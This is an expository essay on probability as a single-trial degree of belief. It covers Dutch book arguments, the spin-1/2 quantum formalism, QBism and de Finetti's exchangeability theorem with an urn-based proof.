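# Probability as degree of belief for a single trial: the quantum de Finetti theorem and the link to long-run frequencies

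## The question and the background it needs

The interpretation of probability is the part of philosophy concerned with what a statement such as "the probability is 1/2" means. With coins and dice, it is easy to switch from one toss to many without noticing. The question is harder for an event that happens only once. For example, physics gives a probability of 1/2 that a single radioactive atom with a half-life of one minute will decay within the next minute. After that minute, the atom either has decayed or has not, and neither result by itself corresponds to 1/2. So the number seems to concern something besides the outcome, perhaps other atoms of the same kind, a tendency in this atom, or the expectations of the person timing it.

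For subjective Bayesians, a probability is one person's degree of belief about one event, and its definition does not depend on how often such events happen. In 2001, the physicists Carlton Caves, Christopher Fuchs and Rüdiger Schack argued that this view holds even in quantum mechanics, where it seems hardest to defend. They relied on a betting argument called the Dutch book, on Gleason's theorem about quantum measurements, and on the quantum de Finetti theorem, which concerns long sequences of quantum systems that a person sees no reason to distinguish.

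### Three readings of one number

On the frequency reading, a probability is the fraction of trials that have a given outcome. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn counted only trials that actually take place. For one atom that fraction can only be 0 or 1, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) points out, because a single trial has a single outcome. Later frequentists, including Richard von Mises, moved to the limiting frequency, the value that the fraction approaches in an endless sequence of trials. The 1/2 then belongs to a sequence of atoms, and the single atom has no probability of its own. Von Mises accepted this, writing that the phrase "probability of death", when applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us".

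A chance, by contrast, is a probability that is supposed to be a feature of the world without being a frequency. Karl Popper proposed an account of this sort in 1957, with quantum mechanics in mind and a radium atom as his example. He called it a propensity, by which he meant the tendency of an experimental arrangement to produce a certain limiting frequency if someone runs it repeatedly. In 1973, Ronald Giere dropped the reference to repetition and assigned the propensity to the single trial. On Giere's account, the atom has a tendency of strength 1/2 to decay within the minute, and would have it even if there were no other atoms and nobody to hold an opinion.

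On the degree-of-belief reading, the 1/2 is how strongly a person, whom the literature calls the agent, believes that the atom will decay within the minute. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician for whom the theorem is named, measured this belief by a price. If a ticket pays one dollar when the atom decays within the minute and nothing otherwise, an agent with degree of belief 1/2 thinks fifty cents is a fair price and would buy or sell the ticket for that. The agent must be willing to do both because, as Gillies (2000) explains in *The subjective theory*, someone who knew they would only be buying would benefit from naming a low price, which would no longer measure what they believe. Gillies adds that on this reading people should talk about Ms A's probability or Mr B's instead of *the* probability of an event, and that the two may differ even when both people are reasonable and have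 the same evidence. The strictest subjectivists require little beyond coherence, which means that no combination of bets at the agent's prices guarantees a loss, and a rule for revising beliefs when evidence comes in.

One can hold more than one of these readings at once. According to Leifer (2014), in *"It from bit" and the quantum probability rule*, a common position among philosophers of probability combines degrees of belief with chances, using the chances to account for probabilistic laws. David Lewis's Principal Principle of 1980 is the usual way to connect the two. Roughly, an agent who knows the chance of an event, and has no inside information about the outcome, should set their degree of belief equal to that chance. Leifer himself thinks degrees of belief suffice on their own.

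### What subjectivists deny about frequencies

In *Quantum probabilities as Bayesian probabilities*, Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001) assign probabilities primarily to a single system or a single run of an experiment, and define them without reference to limiting frequencies. On this subjectivist view, probability and frequency are separate concepts, but frequencies are still relevant. Probabilities can be used to predict frequencies, though only probabilistically, and frequencies from past experiments are valuable information for setting the probabilities of future trials.

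Suppose an agent gives each toss of a coin probability 1/2 for heads and considers the tosses independent. The agent can then calculate a probability of about 96 per cent for getting between 40 and 60 heads in a hundred tosses, which is a degree of belief about a frequency. Another agent, unsure whether the coin is fair, sees it land heads ninety times in a hundred and raises the price of the next ticket on heads. In neither case does the count of heads define the probability. Anyone can check the count in the record of tosses, but finding out the probability requires asking the agent.

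### Why quantum mechanics looked like the counterexample

Physics before quantum mechanics fit the view of probability as degree of belief fairly well. Caves, Fuchs and Schack (2001), in *Unknown Quantum States*, use the example of a European roulette wheel, which has 37 numbers. A player with no special information gives each number probability 1/37. A second player, who has measured the ball's position and velocity just after the croupier launched it, gives a few numbers most of the probability. Neither player has the true probabilities. With precise enough data, a player could use Newtonian mechanics to predict the result with certainty, so any probability strictly between 0 and 1 depends on something the player does not know. It is therefore fairly natural to treat that probability as the player's own degree of belief.

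That explanation fails for the atom. In standard quantum mechanics, no hidden fact about the atom determines when it will decay. (Some theories do include such facts, Bohmian mechanics being the best known, but Caves and his co-authors set them aside.) A physicist who knows everything about the atom still arrives at 1/2, so ignorance can't explain this number as it explained the 1/37.

Caves and colleagues raise the resulting objections themselves, as a series of questions. One is how quantum probabilities can fail to be objective properties when a physical law prescribes them. Two gamblers can reasonably disagree about a horse's chances, but a student who applies the law and gets 1/3 where the textbook has 1/2 seems to have made a mistake.

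Another worry is that treating probabilities as degrees of belief makes them arbitrary. To get any probabilities out of quantum theory, a physicist must first assign the system a quantum state, the mathematical object that gives a probability for every outcome of every measurement. If the state only expresses what the physicist believes, it is unclear what prevents a careless or eccentric physicist from assigning any state at all, yet physicists in laboratories do not appear to choose states so freely.

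The remaining questions come from experiment. Physicists have compared predicted probabilities with measured frequencies in many experiments and found that they match, so the experiments seem to measure the probabilities themselves. In a laboratory procedure called tomography, the experimenter even seems to measure the quantum state. A device, such as a crystal driven by a laser, prepares many systems one after another. The experimenter measures a large sample of them in several different ways and infers the state that the device produces. Textbooks describe this as finding an unknown quantum state. But if a state is somebody's belief, then somebody must already have it, and Caves and his co-authors concede that on their view an "unknown quantum state" is an oxymoron. They therefore need to explain what the experimenter is doing.

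### The quantum theory of one particle

A spin-1/2 particle is about the simplest system that shows all this, and it can illustrate almost everything needed here. When such a particle, such as a silver atom, flies through a suitably uneven magnetic field, it bends in one of only two directions. We call these results "up" and "down" along the magnet's direction. The experimenter can point the magnet in any direction in space, and each setting is a different measurement.

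For every direction **n**, there is a quantum state that makes the result "up along **n**" certain. This state is *pure*, meaning it is not a mixture of other states. An arrow of length 1 pointing along **n** represents it, so the pure states together form the surface of a sphere.

Often an agent is less well placed. Suppose the agent believes to degree 3/4 that a machine has prepared "up along z", and to degree 1/4 that it has prepared "down along z". The state that the agent should use is a mixture of the two, and its arrow is their weighted average, which has length 3/4 − 1/4 = 1/2 and points along z. Mixed states fill the inside of the ball. The general formula for a state, pure or mixed, is

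ρ = ½(I + **S**·**σ**) = ½(I + S₁σ₁ + S₂σ₂ + S₃σ₃),

where **S** is the arrow, of length at most 1, and I is the identity matrix. The σ's are three fixed two-by-two matrices named after Wolfgang Pauli. Written row by row they are σ₁ = (0, 1; 1, 0), σ₂ = (0, −i; i, 0) and σ₃ = (1, 0; 0, −1). Physicists call ρ the *density operator*. At the centre of the ball, where **S** = 0, every magnet setting has probability 1/2 for "up".

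Every point inside the ball can be written as a mixture in infinitely many ways, so nobody can tell from a density operator which mixture lies behind it. For example, the arrow of length 1/2 along z is also the plain average of two pure-state arrows that lean 60 degrees from z on opposite sides. An agent who is undecided between those two pure states therefore uses the same ρ as the agent with the machine above.

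Outcomes have operators as well. The operator for "up along **m**" is the projector Π = ½(I + **m**·**σ**), the same matrix as the pure state that makes this outcome certain. The Born rule connects states with outcomes:

p = tr(ρΠ),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. For a spin-1/2 particle the rule comes down to p = ½(1 + **S**·**m**). If the state is pure this is ½(1 + cos θ), with θ the angle between the arrow and the magnet.

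Suppose the state is "up along z" and the magnet is turned 60 degrees away from z. Since cos 60° = 1/2, the probability of "up" is ½(1 + ½) = 3/4. The matrices give the same answer. The state is ρ = (1, 0; 0, 0) and the projector is Π = (3/4, √3/4; √3/4, 1/4). Their product is (3/4, √3/4; 0, 0), with trace 3/4. At 0 degrees the probability is 1, and at 90 degrees it is 1/2, the same as for the atom. The calculation concerns one particle and one measurement. A frequentist, a believer in chances and a subjectivist would all do it in the same way, but they would disagree about what the 3/4 means.

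### Other measurements, and more than one particle

A magnet measurement has two outcomes, but other measurements on the same particle can have more. For example, an experimenter might toss a fair coin, set the magnet along z for heads and along x for tails, and record both the setting and the result. Each of the four possible outcomes has an operator equal to half a projector, and the four operators sum to the identity. A *generalized measurement*, or POVM (positive operator-valued measure), is any set of positive operators that sum to the identity. A positive operator is one that never gives a negative probability. The Born rule still gives the probability of the outcome with operator E as p = tr(ρE).

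Caves and colleagues give a more elegant example, again with four outcomes. It uses four directions that point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron, and each outcome's operator is half the projector along one of them. If the particle's arrow points to one of the corners, that corner's outcome has probability 1/2 and the other three have 1/6 each. No state gives any outcome a probability above 1/2. Different states lead to different sets of four probabilities, so the probabilities determine ρ. A magnet with a single setting cannot determine ρ, because its outcome probabilities depend only on the component of the arrow along the magnet. Tomography therefore needs either a measurement like the tetrahedron or several magnet settings.

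For several particles, quantum theory combines their separate descriptions with the *tensor product*, written ⊗. Two-by-two matrices describe one spin-1/2 particle, four-by-four matrices describe two, and matrices with 2ᴺ rows describe N. If an agent assigns each of two particles the state ρ and sees no connection between them, the joint state is ρ ⊗ ρ, and the probability of a pair of results is the product of the separate probabilities.

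Most joint states are not of this form. Some are *entangled*, meaning they are not even mixtures of product states. In one well-known entangled state of two particles, the state of each particle alone is at the centre of the ball, with probability 1/2 for "up" in every direction. Yet if two experimenters both measure along z, their results are certain to agree. The joint state is pure, so an agent who assigns it has the most informative possible description of the pair but the least informative one of each particle.

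A last definition belongs to probability theory in general. Trials are *i.i.d.*, independent and identically distributed, when every trial has the same probabilities and no trial tells the agent anything about another. In symbols,

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_N) = p(x₁) p(x₂) ⋯ p(x_N).

Measuring every particle in the joint state ρ ⊗ ρ ⊗ ⋯ ⊗ ρ in the same way gives results of this form. If the probability of "up" is 3/4 for each particle, the sequence up, up, down has probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64, and so does any other order of two ups and one down.

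An agent whose i.i.d. assignment gives "up" probability 3/4 on each trial must still give it 3/4 after seeing a hundred downs in a row, because the assignment rules out learning from earlier trials. Anyone who would start to doubt the 3/4 after such a run did not have an i.i.d. assignment, however alike the trials seemed. For those who believe in objective probabilities, i.i.d. is the standard description of a repeated experiment, with the true probabilities often unknown. Subjectivists cannot use that description, because they do not believe that true probabilities exist. De Finetti's work on repeated trials started from this difficulty.

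### From Ramsey to QBism

The logician Frank Ramsey and de Finetti developed the degree-of-belief theory independently and at almost the same time. Ramsey wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 and read much of it to Cambridge University's Moral Sciences Club, but the essay came out only in 1931, the year after he died at 26. De Finetti had a complete exposition by April 1928, as Gillies recounts, and published first, in 1930. Ramsey never heard of de Finetti, who seems not to have read Ramsey until after 1937, the year of de Finetti's best-known paper on the subject.

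The American statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory a new basis in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), deriving both an agent's probabilities and the values the agent puts on outcomes from preferences alone. Savage also did much to make de Finetti known to English-speaking statisticians. De Finetti stated his view without qualification in the preface to the 1974 English edition of his *Theory of Probability*, which Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part I)* quotes. The post takes its title, including the capitals, from de Finetti's statement of his thesis.

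Meanwhile, mathematicians had extended de Finetti's theorem on repeated trials to quantum theory, for reasons mostly unrelated to betting. Erling Størmer proved a version in 1969 for infinite tensor products of abstract algebras, and Robin Hudson and Graham Moody proved another in 1976. Their proofs use advanced mathematics.

Caves, Fuchs and Schack came to the theorem from quantum information theory, where "unknown quantum states" appear in nearly every paper. They did most of the work at workshops in Benasque in 1998 and Cambridge in 1999, and in March 2001 produced a proof that needs little beyond linear algebra. Their general argument about quantum probabilities followed in September. *Notes on a Paulian Idea* (2001), Fuchs's collection of letters from 1995 to 2001, contains some of the background. One letter, sent in May 1998 to the physicist Charles Bennett and many others, is titled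 "Probability Does Not Exist". Fuchs opens the volume with seven axioms of quantum mechanics, including density operators, the tensor product and the Born rule, and challenges the reader to find a reason for each in terms of information. He expected that whatever could not be explained this way would be the first real glimpse of quantum reality.

The 2001 papers call quantum states "states of knowledge". Fuchs and Schack later replaced "knowledge" with "belief", and by about 2010 the resulting view was called QBism, from Quantum Bayesianism. It treats all quantum states and quantum probabilities, including those from pure states, as an agent's own degrees of belief. According to Leifer, David Deutsch and David Wallace's version of the many-worlds interpretation, in which every outcome of a measurement occurs in some branch of the universe, also adopts subjective probability.

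## A single bet on a single event

Paying fifty cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the atom decays is one case of the general bet that Caves and colleagues use to define probability. The agent names a number p for an event E. A bookmaker then picks a payoff x, and the agent pays px for a ticket worth x if E occurs and nothing if it does not. The bookmaker may pick a negative x, in which case the agent sells the ticket instead of buying it. If p = 1/2 and x = −100 dollars, the agent receives fifty dollars and owes a hundred if E occurs. Someone whose degree of belief in E is p will accept the bet for any x, positive or negative.

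De Finetti (1933), in *On the Probability Concept*, gives the example of a person who sets the ratio of price to payoff at 0.30, and so will pay 3, 30 or 300 lire for a promise of 10, 100 or 1,000. Weiss (2026), in *Redesigning Quantum Theory*, explains why the price should grow in proportion to the payoff. Ten tickets that pay ten dollars each bring in the same amount as one that pays a hundred, so the ten together should cost the same as the one.

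### Prices that guarantee a loss

The agent may name any numbers, but some of them let the bookmaker construct a Dutch book, a set of bets that the agent finds acceptable individually but that together guarantee the agent a loss. Sometimes one bet is enough. An agent who names a negative price for a ticket is offering to pay someone to take it. An agent who is certain that E will occur but names 0.9 has agreed to sell a ticket for ninety cents, knowing they will have to pay its holder a dollar.

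The rule for adding probabilities takes three bets. Consider a football match, and let A be a home win, B a draw, and C the event "A or B", that the home side avoids defeat. A and B cannot both happen. The agent's prices for one-dollar tickets on A, B and C are a, b and c, and the bookmaker picks payoffs x, y and z. The agent's net gain is then:

| Result | Net gain |
|---|---|
| Home win | (1 − a)x − by + (1 − c)z |
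| Draw | −ax + (1 − b)y + (1 − c)z |
| Home defeat | −ax − by − cz |

The bookmaker wants payoffs that make all three lines negative. The lines are three linear expressions in the three payoffs, so the bookmaker can produce any three gains, including a loss in every line, unless the determinant of the coefficients is zero. Subtracting the bottom row from the other two leaves (1, 0, 1; 0, 1, 1; −a, −b, −c), whose determinant is a + b − c. The bookmaker can therefore guarantee the agent a loss unless c = a + b, which is the addition rule.

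Suppose the agent sets prices of 0.4 for a home win (A), 0.4 for a draw (B) and 0.7 for "win or draw" (C). The prices for A and B add up to 0.8, which is more than the price for C, so the bookmaker sells the agent $100 tickets on A and B for $40 each and buys a $100 ticket on C from the agent for $70. In the notation above, x = y = 100 and z = −100.

| Result | Ticket on a win | Ticket on a draw | Ticket sold on "win or draw" | Total |
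|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | +60 | −40 | −30 | −10 |
| Draw | −40 | +60 | −30 | −10 |
| Home defeat | −40 | −40 | +70 | −10 |

Had the agent named 0.9 for C, the bookmaker would have reversed all three bets and won ten dollars again.

De Finetti's example is a contest that someone can win, draw or lose. At prices of 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30, an opponent can spend 90 lire on three tickets, one for each result, that each pay 100 lire if correct, and is sure to collect 100. At 0.50, 0.20 and 0.40, the opponent sells the three tickets for 110 lire and pays out 100. Whoever sets the prices avoids a sure loss only if the prices sum to one. This requirement follows from the addition rule and the price of 1 for a certain event. Caves and colleagues see no justification for it apart from betting, though textbooks often treat it as too obvious to need a reason.

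The agent in the table loses ten dollars in one afternoon, on what may be the only match they ever bet on. By contrast, a casino that pays 35 to 1 on a single roulette number out of 37 relies on many spins for its profit, and a visitor may well leave with winnings after one spin. Caves and his co-authors stress that the agent's loss occurs on a single event, because this means the argument needs no averages or repeated bets. A subjectivist can therefore derive the rules of probability from it before saying anything about frequencies.

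### Bets that the bookmaker calls off

A conditional probability, written p(A|B), is the price of a bet on A that the bookmaker calls off if B does not happen, returning the agent's money. Weiss derives the usual rule by taking such a ticket apart. It pays a dollar if A and B both happen, and it refunds its own price if B fails. Two ordinary tickets do the same job, one paying a dollar on "A and B" and the other paying p(A|B) on "not B". The prices should therefore agree:

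p(A|B) = p(A and B) + p(A|B)(1 − p(B)),

which simplifies to p(A and B) = p(A|B)p(B).

Suppose the agent gives rain a probability of 0.5 and "rain and a home win" 0.15. The agent's price for a bet on a home win that is called off if the day is dry should then be 0.15/0.5 = 0.3. If the agent names 0.4 instead, the bookmaker sells the agent a hundred-dollar ticket on this called-off bet for forty dollars. The bookmaker also buys from the agent a hundred-dollar ticket on "rain and a home win" for fifteen dollars and a forty-dollar ticket on a dry day for twenty. The agent has paid forty dollars and received thirty-five. The payments on the tickets cancel whatever the weather and the score, so the agent loses five dollars.

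The 0.3 is the price the agent names before the match for a conditional bet. Coherence at a single time does not require the agent to price an ordinary ticket on the home side at 0.3 once rain starts to fall. According to *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*, Ian Hacking was the first to notice this, in 1967. As long as the new prices obey the rules among themselves, no set of bets placed at those prices alone guarantees a loss. David Lewis argued for this requirement using bets spread over two times, but his argument assumes that the agent has committed in advance to a policy for changing prices. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, reports that fewer philosophers accept it than accept the single-time argument. Whether the requirement holds matters for learning from repeated trials.

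### Why obeying the rules helps

So far the argument shows only that people who break the rules of probability are exposed to a guaranteed loss. If people who keep the rules were equally exposed, nobody would have a reason to keep them. In 1955 John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved the converse Dutch book theorem, which rules this out. If an agent's prices obey the rules, no finite set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss.

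The football match shows why. If the agent corrects the price of C to 0.8, a home defeat has the remaining 0.2. We can then weight the three gains in the first table by 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and add them up. The coefficient of x is 0.4 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0, and those of y and z are also zero. The weighted sum is therefore zero whatever payoffs the bookmaker picks. If all three gains were negative, the sum would be negative, so the bookmaker cannot make the agent lose in every case. The sum is an expected value, but its weights are the agent's own degrees of belief about this match, so it does not require the match to be repeated.

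### Must the agent take the bets?

Philosophers accept the theorem and its converse but have found many problems with the inference from bad prices to irrational beliefs.

The most obvious objection is that people can decline to bet. Those who hold incoherent beliefs but never bet lose nothing, and few people will meet a bookmaker skilled enough to exploit them. Even someone who likes to bet may not treat buying and selling alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* cites Darrell Rowbottom's observation that the seller of a ticket gets money now and pays later, if at all, which many people prefer to the reverse. Large stakes frighten people, and small ones, as Ramsey noted, may not be worth the bother. One can stipulate, as Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter did in 1976, that the agent has to post prices and an opponent then picks the side and size of every bet.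 But one then needs a further argument to show that what is foolish under those conditions is irrational outside them.

If the bookmaker in the football example had reversed all three bets, the agent would have won ten dollars for certain. Hájek calls this a "Czech book", and it seems to be as good a reason to be incoherent as the Dutch book is to be coherent. He repairs the argument by assuming that agents accept favourable bets as well as exactly fair ones. Coherent agents can then also make sure gains if someone sells them tickets cheaply enough, but only incoherent agents are open to sure losses.

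The requirement to accept bets jointly is harder to defend. The addition rule depends on it, since none of the three football bets loses for certain on its own. Someone with four dollars who needs two for the bus home might happily risk two dollars on either of two bets but refuse to take both, because losing both would mean walking. In Hájek's example, he may be confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood, but she hates his betting on politics, so placing the first bet changes the right price for the second.

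A common solution to the bus fare problem is to pay out in units of utility, which measure how much the agent values an outcome, instead of dollars. However, the standard way to define these units relies on a theorem about preferences that already implies the rules of probability, which makes the bookmaker argument redundant. Small stakes also help, but only approximately. For the match, with ten dollars at stake and no bus to catch, accepting the three bets together seems reasonable. But the rules are supposed to hold for all beliefs, including those where the bets interfere with one another.

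### A bad bet or a bad belief?

Suppose the agent accepts every bet and loses. David Christensen has asked what this loss has to do with belief. If a Bayesian police force tortured everyone whose opinions violated the probability rules, violating them would be unwise, but the torture would not show that anything was wrong with those opinions.

Ramsey's own remarks suggest a better reading, which Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt have developed. On this reading, the agent's fault exists before any bet, and the loss only illustrates it. A ticket on "win or draw" pays in exactly the same cases as a pair of tickets on "win" and "draw". The agent in the example values the single ticket at seventy dollars and the pair at eighty, and so values the same thing differently depending on how it is described. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". The bookmaker's motives and the agent's right to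 refuse are then irrelevant. The worry about joint acceptance remains, because someone with a bus to catch can deny that the pair is worth the sum of the two tickets' separate values.

Others have tried to leave preferences out altogether. Colin Howson and Peter Urbach argue that incoherent agents regard every bet in some set as fair, though the bets cannot all be fair. Christensen considers "simple agents", who value only money and value each dollar equally, and extends the result to everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that calling a bet fair still involves valuing things, so the fault lies in beliefs and preferences together. It concludes that the argument does show a defect in how the agent evaluates options, given idealized assumptions about how belief guides that evaluation. It also reports Brian Hedden's point that to work out that a bet at price p is fair, one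 uses p for the event and 1 − p for its failure, which assumes part of what the argument is meant to prove.

Full coherence is a considerable idealization, because it requires agents to have already worked out every consequence of what they know. For example, 1/2 seems a sensible degree of belief that the millionth decimal digit of π is even, for someone who has not looked it up. But the statement is either necessarily true or necessarily false, so one side of a bet at that price is mathematically certain to lose, and full coherence would require a degree of belief of 0 or 1. This limitation matters little for an atom or a football match, where logic leaves the result open.

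Caves and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by defining probabilities as betting odds, so for them the belief and the price cannot differ. A critic can still ask whether a number defined this way captures everything people mean by belief. The definition also does not justify adding up the bets, which the argument still assumes when it is applied to quantum mechanics.

### Other routes to the same rules

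Subjectivists also have an argument that needs no bookmaker. Ramsey and Savage began from a person's preferences between options. If these preferences meet certain conditions, for example that someone who prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water also prefers tea to water, the person can be represented as having degrees of belief that obey the probability rules and choosing the option with the highest expected value. The conditions are the weak point. Some are plausible demands on a rational person, but Hájek notes that others, such as continuity, are there mostly to make the mathematics work.

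Accuracy arguments do not rely on preferences between bets. They score degrees of belief by their distance from the truth, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not. With squared distance, the agent who gave 0.4 to a home win, 0.4 to a draw and 0.7 to one or the other gets a penalty of 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.61 if the home side wins, the same for a draw, and 0.81 for a defeat. If the three numbers are replaced by 11/30, 11/30 and 22/30, so that the third is the sum of the first two, the penalties fall to about 0.607, 0.607 and 0.807. The coherent numbers are therefore closer to the truth whatever the result. The scoring rule is still open to dispute, since one has to say why squared distance, or something sufficiently like it, is the right measure of error.

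Hájek, in *Arguments For – Or Against – Probabilism?*, counts four important arguments for the rules, based on bets, preferences, accuracy and calibration, and finds that they have much the same structure. The first three apply to a single match. Calibration is the agreement between degrees of belief and frequencies: it should rain on about 70 per cent of the days to which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent probability of rain. A subjectivist who wants to define probability for one event without frequencies therefore cannot reasonably start from calibration.

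### How much coherence leaves open

Even if one accepts the rules in full, they settle very few numbers. De Finetti compared them with formal logic. Someone who believes that Socrates is a tree and that trees are snakes has to conclude that Socrates is a snake, and it is not the logician's business to correct the premises. Coherence likewise connects an agent's probabilities with one another and leaves the agent responsible for choosing them. The exception is certainty, where any price other than 1 or 0 gives money away. (In quantum theory, certainty about one measurement turns out to fix the probabilities for others too.)

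The two roulette players that Caves and colleagues imagine can assign very different probabilities to the same spin. The first gives every number 1/37. Suppose the second, who has measured the ball's motion, gives six neighbouring pockets 0.15 each and spreads the remaining 0.10 over the other 31. Both sets of probabilities add up to one, so no bookmaker can make a Dutch book against either player. A ticket that pays 37 dollars if the ball lands in a particular one of the six pockets is worth one dollar to the first player and $5.55 to the second. If the first sells it to the second for three dollars, both expect to profit. One of them will lose money when the ball stops, but neither has accepted a guaranteed loss.

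The players disagree because they know different things. A third player, who has seen nothing, is a harder case for the subjectivist. This player gives number 17 a probability of 1/2 and each of the other 36 numbers 1/72, because he was born on the 17th. These probabilities also add up to one. Other people at the table will gladly sell him tickets on 17 and will probably profit, but they can't be certain of a profit because 17 may come up.

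Subjective and objective Bayesians disagree about the birthday player. The American physicist Edwin Jaynes, the best-known objective Bayesian, held that people with the same information should assign the same probability. This player knows nothing about the wheel that distinguishes 17 from the other numbers, so for Jaynes 1/2 is a mistake, and 1/37 is the only correct answer for anyone in that position. De Finetti would very likely have chosen 1/37 himself. In 1933 he accepted counting equally probable cases in games and consulting frequencies in statistics as practical aids to judgement, and he thought that some reasons are so natural that all sensible people end up agreeing. He denied only that their agreement makes the number an objective fact. Coherence permits all three players' numbers, so it cannot settle the disagreement, and Jaynes needs a further principle for deriving probabilities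 from information.

The first two roulette players fit either view, because their information differs. The 2001 papers by Caves, Fuchs and Schack quote Jaynes with approval, but Fuchs has since sided with de Finetti. In *QBism, Polishing Some Points*, Fuchs and Stacey (2025) answer an objection from the physicist Markus Mueller, who finds the distinction artificial. Mueller accepts that people with different backgrounds assign different probabilities, but he argues that there should be one right probability given x, where x is everything an agent knows, remembers and sees at this moment.

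Fuchs and Stacey reply that no agent ever has x. They argue that a person's beliefs never form a complete list that determines the answer, and that even a single agent at a single moment could assign more than one probability. They follow the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, who holds that assigning a probability always involves a leap of faith. Their reply is convincing as a description of how people arrive at probabilities, but weaker as a refutation of Mueller, because a rule may exist even if nobody can collect everything needed to apply it. Fuchs and Stacey appeal to a picture of the world as unfinished in order to exclude the rule altogether, but no betting argument can establish that picture.

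## A coin of unknown bias

To find the probability that a bent coin lands heads, a statistician would toss it many times and estimate the probability from the results. If probability is a degree of belief, it is hard to say what the statistician is estimating. If a probability is the agent's own price for a ticket, the agent cannot be ignorant of it in the way that they are ignorant of the coin's weight. Caves and colleagues therefore call an "unknown probability" an oxymoron, like an "unknown quantum state". Agents may be unsure what their own prices are, but tossing a coin is not an obvious way to find out.

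The subjectivist needs a way to assign probabilities to the whole series of tosses that explains the statistician's learning without mentioning a true bias. An i.i.d. assignment does not help, because an agent who holds one learns nothing from the tosses. In principle the agent could assign a probability to every possible sequence separately, but ten tosses already have 1,024 sequences, and the number for a thousand tosses has 302 digits. De Finetti found a simple judgement that makes most of these separate assignments unnecessary.

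### Tosses whose order does not matter

An agent assigns a probability p(x₁, …, x_N) to each sequence of N tosses, where 1 stands for heads and 0 for tails. The assignment is *symmetric* if reordering the tosses leaves it unchanged. With three tosses, for example, the sequences 110, 101 and 011 must have the same probability. The probability of a sequence then depends only on its number of heads, so for ten tosses the agent needs just eleven probabilities, one for each number of heads from 0 to 10.

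An assignment is *exchangeable* if it is symmetric and the agent can also extend it, in the same way, to any number of further tosses. In symbols, for every M there must be a symmetric assignment to N + M tosses such that

p(x₁, …, x_N) = Σ p(x₁, …, x_N, x_{N+1}, …, x_{N+M}),

where the sum runs over all possible results of the M extra tosses. An agent with this kind of assignment sees no relevant difference between one toss and another, and would still see none however long the tossing went on. The definition mentions neither a bias nor independence.

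Every i.i.d. assignment is exchangeable, since the order in which we multiply probabilities makes no difference, but many exchangeable assignments are not i.i.d. *de Finetti Style Theorems With Applications to Network Analysis* (2021) gives an example with a square cut into two triangles. Someone picks one of the triangles with equal probability and then drops points at random inside it. Any single point is equally likely to land anywhere in the square. But once we see where one point landed, we know which triangle the others will be in, so the points are not independent.

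### De Finetti's theorem

The square is an example of a mixture of i.i.d. assignments, one for each triangle. It is easy to see that all such mixtures are exchangeable. In a paper that came out in Italian in 1931, de Finetti proved the converse for endless sequences with two possible results per trial: every exchangeable assignment is a mixture of i.i.d. ones. If a sequence of N tosses contains n heads, its probability is

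p(x₁, …, x_N) = ∫₀¹ P(q) qⁿ (1 − q)^(N−n) dq.

The left side is the agent's probability for this exact sequence. The number q ranges over the possible biases, from 0 to 1. For each q, qⁿ(1 − q)^(N−n) is the probability of the sequence under an i.i.d. assignment with probability q for heads, and P(q) is the weight of that assignment in the mixture. The integral adds up these weighted probabilities. The function P is never negative, integrates to 1, and is the same for every N. By de Finetti's theorem, only one P fits the agent's probabilities. For a die, q becomes a list of six probabilities that sum to 1, and the integral runs over all such lists.

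The agent started with prices for sequences of heads and tails, and the theorem supplies P(q). According to Caves and colleagues, an agent who has judged only that the tosses are exchangeable can therefore proceed as if the coin had a real but unknown bias q, with P(q) describing the agent's ignorance of it.

### Drawing from a very large urn

Caves and his co-authors reproduce a short proof that David Heath and William Sudderth published in 1976. It relies on the difference between drawing balls from an urn with and without putting them back.

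Suppose we want the probability that the first n tosses are heads and the next N − n are tails. Since the assignment is extendible, we can treat these N tosses as the start of a much longer series of M tosses. Suppose for the moment that this long series contains exactly m heads. By symmetry, all the ways of arranging the m heads among the M tosses are equally probable. The first N tosses are then like N draws, without replacement, from an urn that holds M balls, of which m say "heads" and the rest "tails". The probability of the sequence is

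[m(m−1)⋯(m−n+1)] × [(M−m)(M−m−1)⋯(M−m−(N−n)+1)] / [M(M−1)⋯(M−N+1)].

The agent does not know m, the number of heads in M tosses, but has a probability for each value of it. The probability of the sequence is therefore the average of this expression over all values of m, weighted by those probabilities.

Now let M grow. Removing a few balls from a huge urn barely changes its composition, so draws without replacement become almost the same as draws with replacement. If 7 balls out of 10 say "heads", the probability of drawing three heads in a row is 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8, or about 0.292. With 700 out of 1,000 it is about 0.3426, and with replacement it would be 0.7³ = 0.343. In the limit, the expression above becomes qⁿ(1 − q)^(N−n), where q is the fraction m/M of heads in the urn. The weights approach a distribution over these fractions, and this distribution is P(q). (A standard compactness theorem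 guarantees such a limit, at least for some sequence of growing values of M, which is enough. The limit need not be a smooth curve. For an agent with an i.i.d. assignment, all the weight is at a single q.)

The proof fails if the agent cannot extend the assignment. Caves and colleagues give a case with only two tosses, in which the agent is certain that the results will differ:

p(0,1) = p(1,0) = 1/2, and p(0,0) = p(1,1) = 0.

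This assignment is symmetric, but no mixture can produce it. Two heads have probability 0 only if all the weight is at q = 0, and two tails have probability 0 only if all of it is at q = 1. The assignment also can't be extended symmetrically to a third toss, because every pair of tosses would have to differ, and with only two possible results, at least two of the three tosses must agree.

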